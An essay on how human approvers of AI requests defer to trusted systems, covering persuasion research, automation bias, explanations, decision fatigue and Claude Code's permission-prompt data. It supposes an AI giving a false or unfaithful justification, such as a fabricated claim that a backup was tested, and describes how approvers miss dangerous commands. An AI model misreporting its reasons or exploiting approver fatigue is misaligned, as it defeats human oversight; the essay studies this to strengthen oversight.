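An approver who has seen an AI system make hundreds of sound requests has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. Approving it on that basis alone is deference, which means accepting a proposal because of who or what made it. The hopeful argument about AI approvals depends on people still weighing reasons when they trust the source, but trust might make an approver read less, and it might also change how they judge the reasons they do read.

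### Careful readers and ambiguous arguments

Involvement does not always remove the influence of the source. Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment on the fictitious XT-100 answering machine, which Chaiken and Maheswaran reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). The table shows whether the arguments and the source influenced people's opinions of the machine directly or by changing their thoughts about it.

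| Participant's opinion | Description | Influence of the arguments | Influence of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | Strong, weak or ambiguous | None | Direct |
| Important | Clear, but at odds with the source | Through thoughts | None |
| Important | Clear, and in line with the source | Through thoughts | Direct |
| Important | Ambiguous | Through thoughts | Direct, and through thoughts |

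A weak description from *Consumer Reports* was at odds with its source, as was a strong one from Kmart.

Chaiken and Maheswaran asked people to list what they had thought about the description, to separate the source's direct influence on ratings from its influence through people's thoughts. Suppose the magazine's name raises people's ratings of the machine. If it also makes their thoughts more favourable, and those thoughts account for the higher ratings, the name probably worked by changing how people thought. If the ratings rise by more than the thoughts can explain, some of the influence was direct.

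The third row supports the HSM's additivity hypothesis, as did Maheswaran and Chaiken's 1991 results. The last row supports its bias hypothesis, which says that a cue creates an expectation about how valid the arguments will be, and that people then interpret the arguments in light of that expectation. The expectation can have the most influence when an argument is ambiguous. If an AI system writes that the April backup "passed most of its checks", an engineer who trusts the system may assume that the failed checks were trivial, while one who doesn't may ask which checks failed.

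According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, participants rated the machine before they listed their thoughts, so some of the thoughts may have been justifications for the rating. The effect of the source on the ratings does not have this problem, because the experimenters decided who saw which source.

A poll can bias people's thinking even when there are no arguments to interpret. In the 1998 poll experiment by Darke and colleagues, students whom the exam policy would affect had thoughts that tended to favour the majority's view, and these thoughts influenced their attitudes. The students came up with their own reasons, but the poll influenced which ones came to mind.

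It is reasonable to read an ambiguous message charitably because it comes from a reliable source, but doing so can lead the reader to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI system's track record makes an engineer 80 per cent sure that a request is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The system's justification is so vague that it could equally well accompany an unsafe request, so it should not change the odds. But the engineer reads it charitably and treats it as twice as likely to accompany a safe request as an unsafe one, which raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If the engineer wanted to be 85 per cent sure before approving, they would now approve the request, although the only real evidence is still the track record.

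The second row of the table is the encouraging one because clear arguments overcame the source's reputation when people thought their opinion mattered. The same effect would help an approver who got a plainly bad justification from a trusted system. It would not help with the false claim that engineers had tested the April backup, because that justification is clear and looks strong. The justification also agrees with the system's good reputation, so the additivity hypothesis predicts that the two will reinforce each other.

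### When trust makes reading seem unnecessary

Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, studied whether people read a message less carefully when they trust its source. They first found that honesty was the quality of a source that people most associated with an accurate message. They then ran three experiments that varied how honest the source seemed. Among people low in need for cognition, opinions depended less on scrutiny of the message when the source seemed honest. People high in need for cognition scrutinised the message to the same extent however honest the source seemed.

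In some of this work, the source seemed honest because they argued against their own interest. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, explain why people then scrutinize the argument less. When a politician tells environmentalists what they want to hear, they can't tell whether the politician believes it or wants their votes. If the politician tells them the opposite, they infer that the case must be strong enough to outweigh the lost votes, and see less need to check it.

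They also found that an unexpected proposal reduces scrutiny only if it makes the source look more honest. Sixty-six students at Ohio State University read the opening of a letter by a student called Bill Johnston about who should get a scholarship. The students trusted Johnston more when he recommended a rival instead of himself. When he recommended a group he did not belong to over one he did, they were surprised but did not trust him more, perhaps because he also seemed disloyal. In a second experiment, this kind of surprise made people examine the message more closely.

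The backup request could have this effect if the AI system comes from a company that charges for storage. Deleting an old backup would cost the company money, so the system may look disinterested, and an engineer who doesn't much enjoy thinking may read the justification less closely. If the same system asked to buy more storage, the engineer would probably read the request more carefully, although buying storage could do far less damage.

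A reputation for expertise may work differently from a reputation for honesty. *Source Expertise and Persuasion* (Clark, Wegener and colleagues, 2012) notes that researchers had thought people scrutinize experts' messages more than non-experts', because they expect an expert's message to be worth thinking about. It adds that this may depend on the position the expert takes. So people could read an AI system's message more closely if they regard the system as brilliant than if they regard it as reliable, though participants in these experiments weren't judging machines.

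Priester and Petty's result fits the HSM's account of trust, but it does not show whether the result would hold if the stakes were higher. Someone low in need for cognition might still read a trusted source carefully if the decision affected them.

### Automation bias

Researchers who studied aircraft cockpits called deference to machines "automation bias". It leads people to make omission errors, where they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to report it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it.

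One demonstration comes from Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick, watching four gauges and reporting their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

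These students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still went along with it, even though they knew they had a perfect source of information on the same screen, probably in part because the joystick task needed constant attention.

Professionals also defer to sources they trust. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46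 per cent. Part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions helping the radiologists, but even the very experienced ones gave wrong ratings more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, presumably meaning ten times the odds, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below that baseline.

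Making people responsible for the result may reduce their deference to automation, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable airline pilots were for their performance in a flight simulator and found no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable causes checking. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on AI in hiring, cites a different flight simulation in which responsibility for accuracy reduced automation bias.

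The same paper reports that two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. This is another reason to doubt that five signatures are much safer than one. People did better when trainers told them about automation bias and urged them to verify the system's output.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

If an AI system gives its reasons, an approver could judge those reasons instead of trusting the source. The explanation helps in this way only if it makes people accept less wrong advice without an equal drop in their acceptance of right advice. If it raises acceptance of both, it is persuading people more than helping them judge the advice.

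Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people who checked factual claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could click to open the two documents the system had used. For each of eight claims, participants then chose either to use the system's prediction or to do more research. The system was wrong about half of the claims.

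The table gives percentages, along with the sensitivity they correspond to.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 36 | 1.0 | 83 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76 | 39 | 1.0 | 57 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71 | 32 | 1.0 | 55 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the predictions, and people in all three groups were equally able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw reasons for the verdict used both right and wrong predictions slightly more often, as they might after seeing an advertisement, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

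The explanations led people to open less of the evidence, and their decisions were just as good. That could be called efficient, but the explanations summarised the documents, and a summary can replace its source only when it is accurate. If the system misreports a test log, an approver who reads only the summary won't find the error.

People who trusted the AI system more reported using the evidence less (correlation −0.29) and followed the system's predictions more (correlation 0.43). This matches what Priester and Petty found with human sources. These are only correlations, though, and noticing mistakes in the evidence may have lowered people's trust in the system.

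A sensitivity of 1.0 is fairly good compared with the 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' analysis, perhaps because the evidence was on the same screen. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies between 10 and 28 per cent of people clicked on links to outside sources. However, everyone in this experiment had access to the evidence, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing "do more research", and the system was wrong half the time, which few workplaces would accept.

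Some participants still looked for a source to trust. Warren and colleagues had removed the publishers' names from the documents, but people tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language. Several took statistics as a sign that a document came from a respectable source. The strong messages in the old exam experiments also relied on statistics.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same fact-checking experiment, also cautions that an explanation can be plausible (it makes sense to people) without being faithful (accurately describing how the model reached its answer). An AI system might justify deleting a backup by citing company policy when the policy had no influence on its choice. An approver who checked the policy would then miss the system's actual reason.

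### Reasons as a diagram

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to make flawed reasoning easier to see by turning an AI system's written reasons into an argument map, a diagram with boxes for premises and conclusions and lines showing how they support or oppose each other. About half of the 204 participants solved verbal logic puzzles, such as working out from a timetable when someone could have gone to the park, and the rest completed patterns of shapes. In each group, some people saw the reasons as a map and others saw the same content as organised text.

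Each person worked on 15 problems. On each one, they gave an answer, read the AI system's reasons and then gave a final answer. The reasons supported a wrong answer for five of the problems.

On the verbal puzzles, people with argument maps followed wrong reasoning less often than people with text, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on the hard puzzles, with no detectable difference on the easy ones. On the shape patterns, people with maps rejected correct reasoning more often, by 19 percentage points, and corrected fewer of the system's errors. An argument map can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, but people had to go back to the picture to check whether a premise about it was true.

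In the verbal puzzles, maps made people high in need for cognition about 20 points less likely to follow wrong reasoning, but made no reliable difference for people low in need for cognition. The exact figures are uncertain because this comparison splits a sample of 107 in half.

A further analysis of both kinds of problem suggests that some of this was general suspicion. The coefficients imply that for each additional standard deviation in need for cognition, maps cut acceptance of wrong reasoning by a further 14 percentage points but also raised rejection of right reasoning by 7. Each person saw five wrong and ten right explanations, so those changes almost cancel out, with 0.72 fewer wrong explanations accepted and 0.70 more right ones rejected. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between need for cognition and the effect of maps on the overall share of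 appropriate decisions. The trade would be worthwhile if accepting bad reasoning did more harm than rejecting good reasoning, as it often would when an action is irreversible.

People's preferences would have been a poor guide to which format to use. They found maps more demanding and less satisfying than text on the verbal puzzles, where maps helped, but more satisfying, engaging and helpful on the shape patterns, where maps did harm. A company that chose its approval screen by asking approvers which they liked could easily pick the worse one.

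Explanations are also of limited use to people who can't judge them. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, gave 30 university students information on eight topics, half of which required some knowledge of chemistry. Students without that knowledge had trouble reasoning about the chemical topics on their own and preferred to rely on the material's conclusions. The researchers swapped the AI and human labels on half of the topics, and students found text with either label equally helpful. Relying on the conclusions did the students no harm in this study, because the researchers had checked all the material for accuracy. The sample was very small.

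### The case for deference

The experiments on automation bias focus on cases where the machine is wrong. If it is usually right, an approver who defers to it may make fewer mistakes than one who judges every case independently. In Skitka's study, for example, students with the automated aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those who could not scored 74 per cent, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access would apparently have done better by copying its answers. Models have improved since then, and *The effect of medical explanations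 from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, notes that they often diagnose as well as physicians and sometimes better.

"Think for yourself" can be bad advice for approvers. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 requests and 98 per cent of them are right. An approver who deferred to the system and approved them all would make 20 mistakes. An approver who judged every request without regard to the system's reputation, and was right 90 per cent of the time, would make 100. If every mistake costs £100, deferring would cost £2,000 and independent judgement £10,000.

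But mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose 55 of the requests are to delete a backup, and five of these would destroy the only usable copy, costing £50,000 each. If the approver checked the backup list, they would catch four of the five harmful deletions but wrongly refuse five of the 50 harmless ones. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Mistakes costing £100 | Mistakes costing £50,000 | Accuracy | Total cost |
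|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every request | 15 | 5 | 98.0% | £251,500 |
| Judge every request independently | 99 | 1 | 90.0% | £59,900 |
| Accept everything except deletions, and judge those | 20 | 1 | 97.9% | £52,000 |

Deferring is the most accurate policy but by far the most expensive. Judging only the deletions is 0.1 percentage points less accurate and costs almost 80% less.

In general, leaving aside the approver's time, it pays to judge a group of requests independently when

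$$B \, h \, C > G \, f \, c$$

Here $B$ and $G$ are the numbers of bad and good requests in the group, $h$ is the share of bad ones the approver would catch, and $f$ is the share of good ones they would wrongly refuse. $C$ is the cost of accepting a bad request and $c$ the cost of refusing a good one. For the deletions, the left side is 5 × 0.8 × £50,000 = £200,000 and the right side is 50 × 0.1 × £100 = £500. The case against deference depends on the approver being able to catch serious mistakes. If they could not recognise any of the bad deletions, $h$ would be zero and judging the requests would only add wrong refusals.

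Skitka's figures allow a similar calculation with real people. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students with it gave 11.2 more correct responses than students without it. On the 12 where it failed, they gave about 6.2 fewer. The aid would have done more harm than good if mistakes on those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as mistakes on the others. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher. The totals add up only if Skitka gave students without the aid full marks on six of the 12 events, because they had no wrong instruction to follow, and this scoring would exaggerate the harm the aid did.

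Rare mistakes also make it hard for approvers to know when to stop deferring. In the example, five requests in 1,000 would be disastrous, so an approver who has handled 200 has a 37 per cent chance of having seen none. The system is right 98 per cent of the time overall but only 91 per cent of the time when it requests a deletion, so an approver who wants to be 95 per cent sure would stop checking a deletion too early if they judged it by the overall record. A company could help by reporting the system's accuracy separately for each type of action, though it may have too few cases to calculate this for the rarest and worst actions.

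### Answering before seeing the AI system's answer

Designers can also try to use the interface to interrupt deference. In cognitive forcing, as Warren and colleagues describe it, a person sees the same information as the AI system and has to make their own prediction before seeing the system's answer. For the backup request, the engineer might first see a list of the company's backups with their latest test results and have to mark which ones are safe to delete. The system's request to delete the March copy would appear only after that. A related approach, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

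Answering first helps because a disagreement shows where a mistake may be. If the approver's errors are independent of the system's, the two would disagree about 116 of the same 1,000 requests. The approver would be right about 18 of these and the system about 98, so an approver who always kept their first answer would do worse than one who always deferred to the system. But an approver who took a second look at all 116 would have a chance to catch 18 of the system's 20 mistakes. The other two would go unnoticed because the approver had made them too.

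Real errors are less independent than this. If a log wrongly records that engineers tested the April backup, the engineer who reads the log first will make the same mistake as the system. The approver's first answer adds most when it is based on something the system did not use.

Answering first may also make people stubborn. In Li and colleagues' study, students stated an opinion before they got any information, and those without relevant knowledge tended to keep it. The people in Berger and colleagues' analysis had also made a judgement first, and they usually kept it even when an AI system correctly contradicted them. Neither result proves that committing to an answer caused the resistance, but both suggest that cognitive forcing could lead people to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. Everyone in Wang and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the system's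 reasons, so that study can't show what effect answering first had.

An approver also needs to know enough to give a meaningful first answer. Someone who has never run a database migration can only guess whether one is safe, and a guess that disagrees with the system is weak evidence that the system is wrong. Asking that person for a fact they can look up, such as the date of the last successful restore, might be more useful.

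Giving a first answer to all 1,000 requests would take almost 17 hours at one minute each, and people who had to do it every time might start clicking anything to get past it. Requiring a first answer only for the 55 deletions would take 55 minutes. The approver would then disagree with the system nine times, and four of those nine requests would be to destroy the only usable copy.

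## Fatigue, habituation and repeated approvals

An approver who reads one dangerous request carefully may still approve the two-hundredth without reading it carefully. The last premise of the hopeful argument is that people keep weighing reasons despite repetition and fatigue.

An approver might scrutinize requests less for at least four reasons. Something else may distract them at the moment of decision, or they may be fatigued from earlier effort. They may be habituated, responding less to a prompt because they have seen it many times. They may also have learned, correctly, that requests are nearly always fine. All four lead people to approve requests without reading them, but they have different remedies.

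| Cause | What makes it worse | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Other tasks at the moment of approval | Removing the other tasks |
| Fatigue | Long stretches of demanding work | Rest |
| Habituation | Seeing the same prompt again and again | Changing how the prompt looks, or time away from it |
| Learning | A long run of harmless requests | Meeting some harmful ones |

### Distraction

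In the 1976 experiments by Petty, Wells and Brock, students listened to a message about tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen. The researchers varied how often the X appeared and whether the message's arguments were strong or weak.

Distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong one less so. A distracted approver who behaved like these students would therefore accept more badly argued requests and refuse more well-argued ones. The students had to keep watching the screen, whereas an approver can often put other work aside. Approvers might do so when the stakes are high, but only if they noticed the stakes while still distracted.

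Heavy workloads also seem to change professional judgements. Handel (2026) found that emergency physicians under high cognitive load ordered more tests in total but fewer of the uncommon tests that target a particular suspicion. The same physicians admitted 28 per cent more patients of the same kind to hospital when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest tenth.

Some of this may be deliberate, since a doctor with no time to investigate has good reason to admit the patient, which is both quick and safe. For an approver, approving is usually quicker but refusing is safer, so a heavy workload could push them either way.

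### Does self-control run out?

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier ones builds up. For years the best-known explanation was ego depletion, a theory Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced in 1998. In this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next.

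The early evidence that depletion impairs performance looked overwhelming, but journals' preference for positive results may have inflated it. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* (Cunningham and Baumeister, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of 198 published experiments with an average effect of Cohen's $d$ = 0.62. With an effect of that size, a random depleted person would do worse than a random rested one about 67 per cent of the time. Another meta-analysis, which included many unpublished studies, found an average of 0.43, and its authors doubted that self-control relies on a limited resource at all.

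Large replications then found much smaller effects. In 2016, a project with 2,141 participants at 23 laboratories found no effect. Dang (2016), in a commentary with the same title as the project's report, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the researchers had simplified the tiring task. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" in a text and then had to override that habit under more complicated rules. The replication used the complicated rules without first building the habit. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, by Dang, Barker and colleagues, describes a later project with 1,775 participants at 12 laboratories, which found a $d$ of 0.10.

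Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet such objections by asking depletion experts to propose the tasks. At some of the 36 laboratories, participants did the letter-crossing task and then worked on unsolvable puzzles while the researchers measured how long they persisted. At the others, they wrote a story under easy or difficult rules and then answered questions that required careful estimation. The researchers tested 3,531 people, but their planned analysis excluded 30 per cent of them, mostly for errors, for not being native speakers or for using their phones. The effect was not significant in that analysis ($d$ = 0.06), but it was significant when nobody was excluded ($d$ = 0.08).

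In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister argues that most failed replications never depleted their participants. Data from Vohs and colleagues give this some support, because the effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue. But participants reported their fatigue after the final task, so some may have felt tired because they had struggled with it.

A longer and harder task produced a clearer effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had participants spend 30 to 40 minutes on a task that required them to look away from whatever flashed on a screen, and then do a second task in which they had to respond to some signals but not others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the first task worsened performance on the second by a $d$ of 0.31 to 0.35.

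In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht finds this result convincing but calls it ordinary mental fatigue. He thinks most of the 1,000 or more earlier studies are still worthless because they tried to deplete people with a few minutes of effort. Baumeister thinks the same result vindicates his theory.

What Inzlicht and Baumeister agree on matters more for approvals than their dispute. Inzlicht writes that tired people become less willing to make an effort, not unable to. Baumeister reports that depleted people could perform well again when researchers offered a good incentive, though they were even more depleted afterwards. So a tired approver could probably still examine a dangerous request if they saw a reason to, though they might then examine later requests less carefully. None of these replications asked tired people to judge arguments, however, so applying the results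 to justifications is an inference.

### Judges before lunch

The best-known evidence from real decisions comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break for food, the rate returned to about 65 per cent.

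The fall from 65 to 5 per cent is suspiciously large. On a bell curve, it is a shift of about 2.0 standard deviations, roughly six times the effect of 30 to 40 minutes of intense effort in the 2025 replication.

Critics found other explanations for at least part of the pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out in 2011 that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that the timing of breaks could also create much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long when a break is near, the last cases in a session will mostly be short, and short cases more often end in refusal.

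Danziger and colleagues had argued that judges could not plan in this way, because they learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. But a judge might guess from a thick file that a case would take time. Later studies of courts have found evidence both for and against decision fatigue, and one unpublished replication found the same parole pattern with a weaker effect.

If part of the effect is real, tired judges would have drifted towards refusing parole because it was easier. Refusal left the prisoner's situation unchanged, took less time and needed a written verdict about half as long. If approval software makes "yes" the easy answer, the same tendency would lead tired people to approve more requests.

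### Nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. A journal accepted their study plan before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls.

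The main test compared nurses on two shifts that overlapped for a few hours in the afternoon. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls. Nurses on the afternoon shift had been at work for about half an hour and had taken four calls. Calls went to the two groups essentially at random, so their callers should have been similar.

Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to rely more on their personal default, meaning the rating they gave most often for that type of call. The odds of doing so were only 1.07 times as high for the morning shift, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.94 to 1.20. If fresh nurses used their default half the time, even the top of that interval would raise the share only to about 55 per cent. The researchers also expected tired nurses to give more cautious ratings, but found a difference of just 0.05 standard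 deviations. They found no sign of fatigue when they compared calls before and after breaks either.

Researchers could easily draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. People who ring a nurse at midnight may well have more urgent problems, so the increase doesn't necessarily show that nurses grew more cautious. Inzlicht and Baumeister both cite studies in which doctors prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as the day went on, and a changing mix of patients could explain some of that increase too.

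The nurse study is good evidence against a large, general effect of tiredness, but it measured habits and caution, not mistakes. If a tired nurse rated some calls too high and others too low, the average could stay the same. In signal detection terms, the study could detect a change in threshold more easily than a loss of sensitivity.

The nurses' work was also more varied than most approvals. A nurse typically took 21 calls in a shift, each from a new person describing a problem, while a developer can get that many almost identical prompts within minutes. Monotony is therefore probably a bigger threat to approvals than ordinary tiredness.

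### Warnings that people stop noticing

Hospital prescribing software has long given doctors repeated warnings about allergies, excessive doses and drug interactions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

Doctors can have a high override rate without being careless, because many alerts are irrelevant. A doctor may have prescribed the same two drugs to a patient for years and already be monitoring the interaction. The overall rate does not show whether doctors still respond to warranted alerts, which is what matters.

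In a 2017 study of primary care, Jessica Ancker and colleagues examined why clinicians ignore alerts. Clinicians were less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, particularly when the alerts were repeats. But workload had no detectable effect, and clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. Clinicians seem to have learned that repeated alerts rarely contain new information, which fits these results better than fatigue does.

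Similar evidence from web browsers suggests that people respond to how reliable a type of warning has been. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about security certificates. Certificate warnings often come from harmless technical errors. The warnings also differed in design, so past reliability may not explain the whole gap, but users had clearly not come to ignore every warning.

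Habituation in the narrower sense also occurs. Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a working week. They reported in 2018 that attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days, and that changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. In a three-week experiment with permission warnings on phones, people who saw changing designs also kept heeding the warnings more than people who saw the standard design. Learning cannot easily explain that benefit, because a new colour or layout contains no information about how dangerous an app is.

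People can miss things simply because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Later experiments suggested that the increase was mostly due to a change of threshold, with people becoming quicker to decide that nothing was there.

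As AI systems improve and bad requests become rarer, approvers may therefore catch a smaller share of them. The total number of misses can still fall. With Wolfe's figures, a person checking 1,000 images would miss 35 tools if half the images contained one, but three if 1 per cent did. Overall safety can improve even if the approver becomes less attentive, though the approver will contribute less to it.

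### Thousands of prompts from a coding agent

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for a piece of work.

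Approving 97 per cent of commands is not by itself evidence of carelessness. If 999 in 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users of the same product object to plans 13 times as often as to commands, so general tiredness is unlikely to explain why they refuse so few commands.

However, people may reject a plan over matters of taste. A developer might send one back to ask for a different database or a simpler design. The 39 per cent therefore shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

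Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that their approvals were of interest. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

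Repetition cannot be the main reason for this failure. Even early in a session, about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command. If testers had stayed as alert as they were early on, the overall share who did not approve it would have risen only from 13.6 to about 17 per cent.

The decline from 17 to 5 per cent is too large to be due to chance unless very few testers were in the later group, but its cause is uncertain. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. If repetition caused the decline, the testers could have been tired, habituated or increasingly confident that every command was safe. Changing how the prompt looks halfway through would help to separate habituation from the other two explanations, and including a few unsafe commands early would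 test the effect of learning to expect safe ones.

The decline may also have occurred because testers became readier to approve prompts, not because they became worse at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Suppose they refused 3 per cent of harmless prompts early in a session, the rate for real users. Refusing 17 per cent of dangerous ones would then give a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.93. If they later refused only 0.5 per cent of harmless prompts, refusing 5 per cent of dangerous ones would give the same sensitivity. To distinguish a change of threshold from a loss of sensitivity, Anthropic would need to publish how often the testers refused harmless prompts at each stage.

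The experiment has other weaknesses as evidence about real approvals. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little outcome-relevant involvement. A tester who understood the command might reasonably have decided that it could not hurt anything that mattered. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and many real mistakes are harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. These biases have opposite effects, so the true rate for developers with something to lose could be higher or lower than 13.6 per cent.

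Anthropic was also promoting an automated alternative to human approval, and low human scores helped its case. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but it does not make the count of 143 refusals wrong. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real. He is an experienced outside developer, but he was commenting on Anthropic's figures and had not collected his own.

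The settings that real users choose partly answer the objection about involvement, because many of these users are working on projects they care about. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62 per cent had used a mode that skips prompts or turned off future prompts for a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

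People who turn off a prompt have decided in advance that reading it is not worth the trouble, which is different from failing to notice a danger. Some may be right, for instance if they keep good backups or run the agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on, though its data do not show how well they would do it.

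### When reading a request pays

Ignoring most prompts can be rational. Andersson and colleagues derived their predictions about nurses from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people compare the benefit of information with the mental cost of acquiring it. For an approver, a simple version of the comparison is that reading a request pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the request is bad, $d$ is the chance that reading would reveal this (not Cohen's $d$), $L$ is the loss from approving a bad request and $c$ is the time and effort reading takes. The left side is the average loss that reading prevents. The rule assumes reading never leads to a wrong refusal, so it favours reading slightly too much.

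Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, reading reveals half of the bad ones, and it takes a dollar's worth of the approver's time. Reading pays if

$$L > \frac{c}{p \times d} = \frac{1}{0.001 \times 0.5} = 2{,}000$$

or $2,000. If the justification is so plausible that reading exposes only one bad request in 20, $d$ falls to 0.05 and the loss has to exceed $20,000. A polished but false case for deleting the March backup is of this kind, though checking the test log could raise $d$ considerably.

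The same rule helps explain why users treat plans and single prompts so differently. If rejections are roughly the cases where users read and found something they disliked, $p \times d$ is about 0.39 for a plan and 0.03 for a prompt. If each reading costs a dollar, a plan is worth reading when a bad one would cost more than about $2.60, which a few minutes of rework could easily exceed. A prompt is worth reading only when a bad one would cost more than about $33. Plans take longer to read, but only a much longer plan would close that gap.

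Distraction lowers $d$, fatigue raises $c$, and a run of harmless requests lowers the approver's estimate of $p$. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea how often requests are bad and then sees $n$ harmless ones in a row should put the chance that the next is bad at $1/(n+2)$. After 50 harmless requests, that chance is 1.9 per cent, so if $d$ is 0.5 and $c$ is a dollar, reading is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds $104. After 998, the loss has to exceed $2,000.

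However, the approver may be wrong about the 998. A request that someone approves unread looks harmless until the damage appears, which may take months. People who stop reading therefore also stop collecting evidence that they should start again. An organisation could correct this by including harmless practice requests that look dangerous and telling approvers straight away when they miss one. This would make any given request more likely to be worth reading, though approvers might read only to pass the test.

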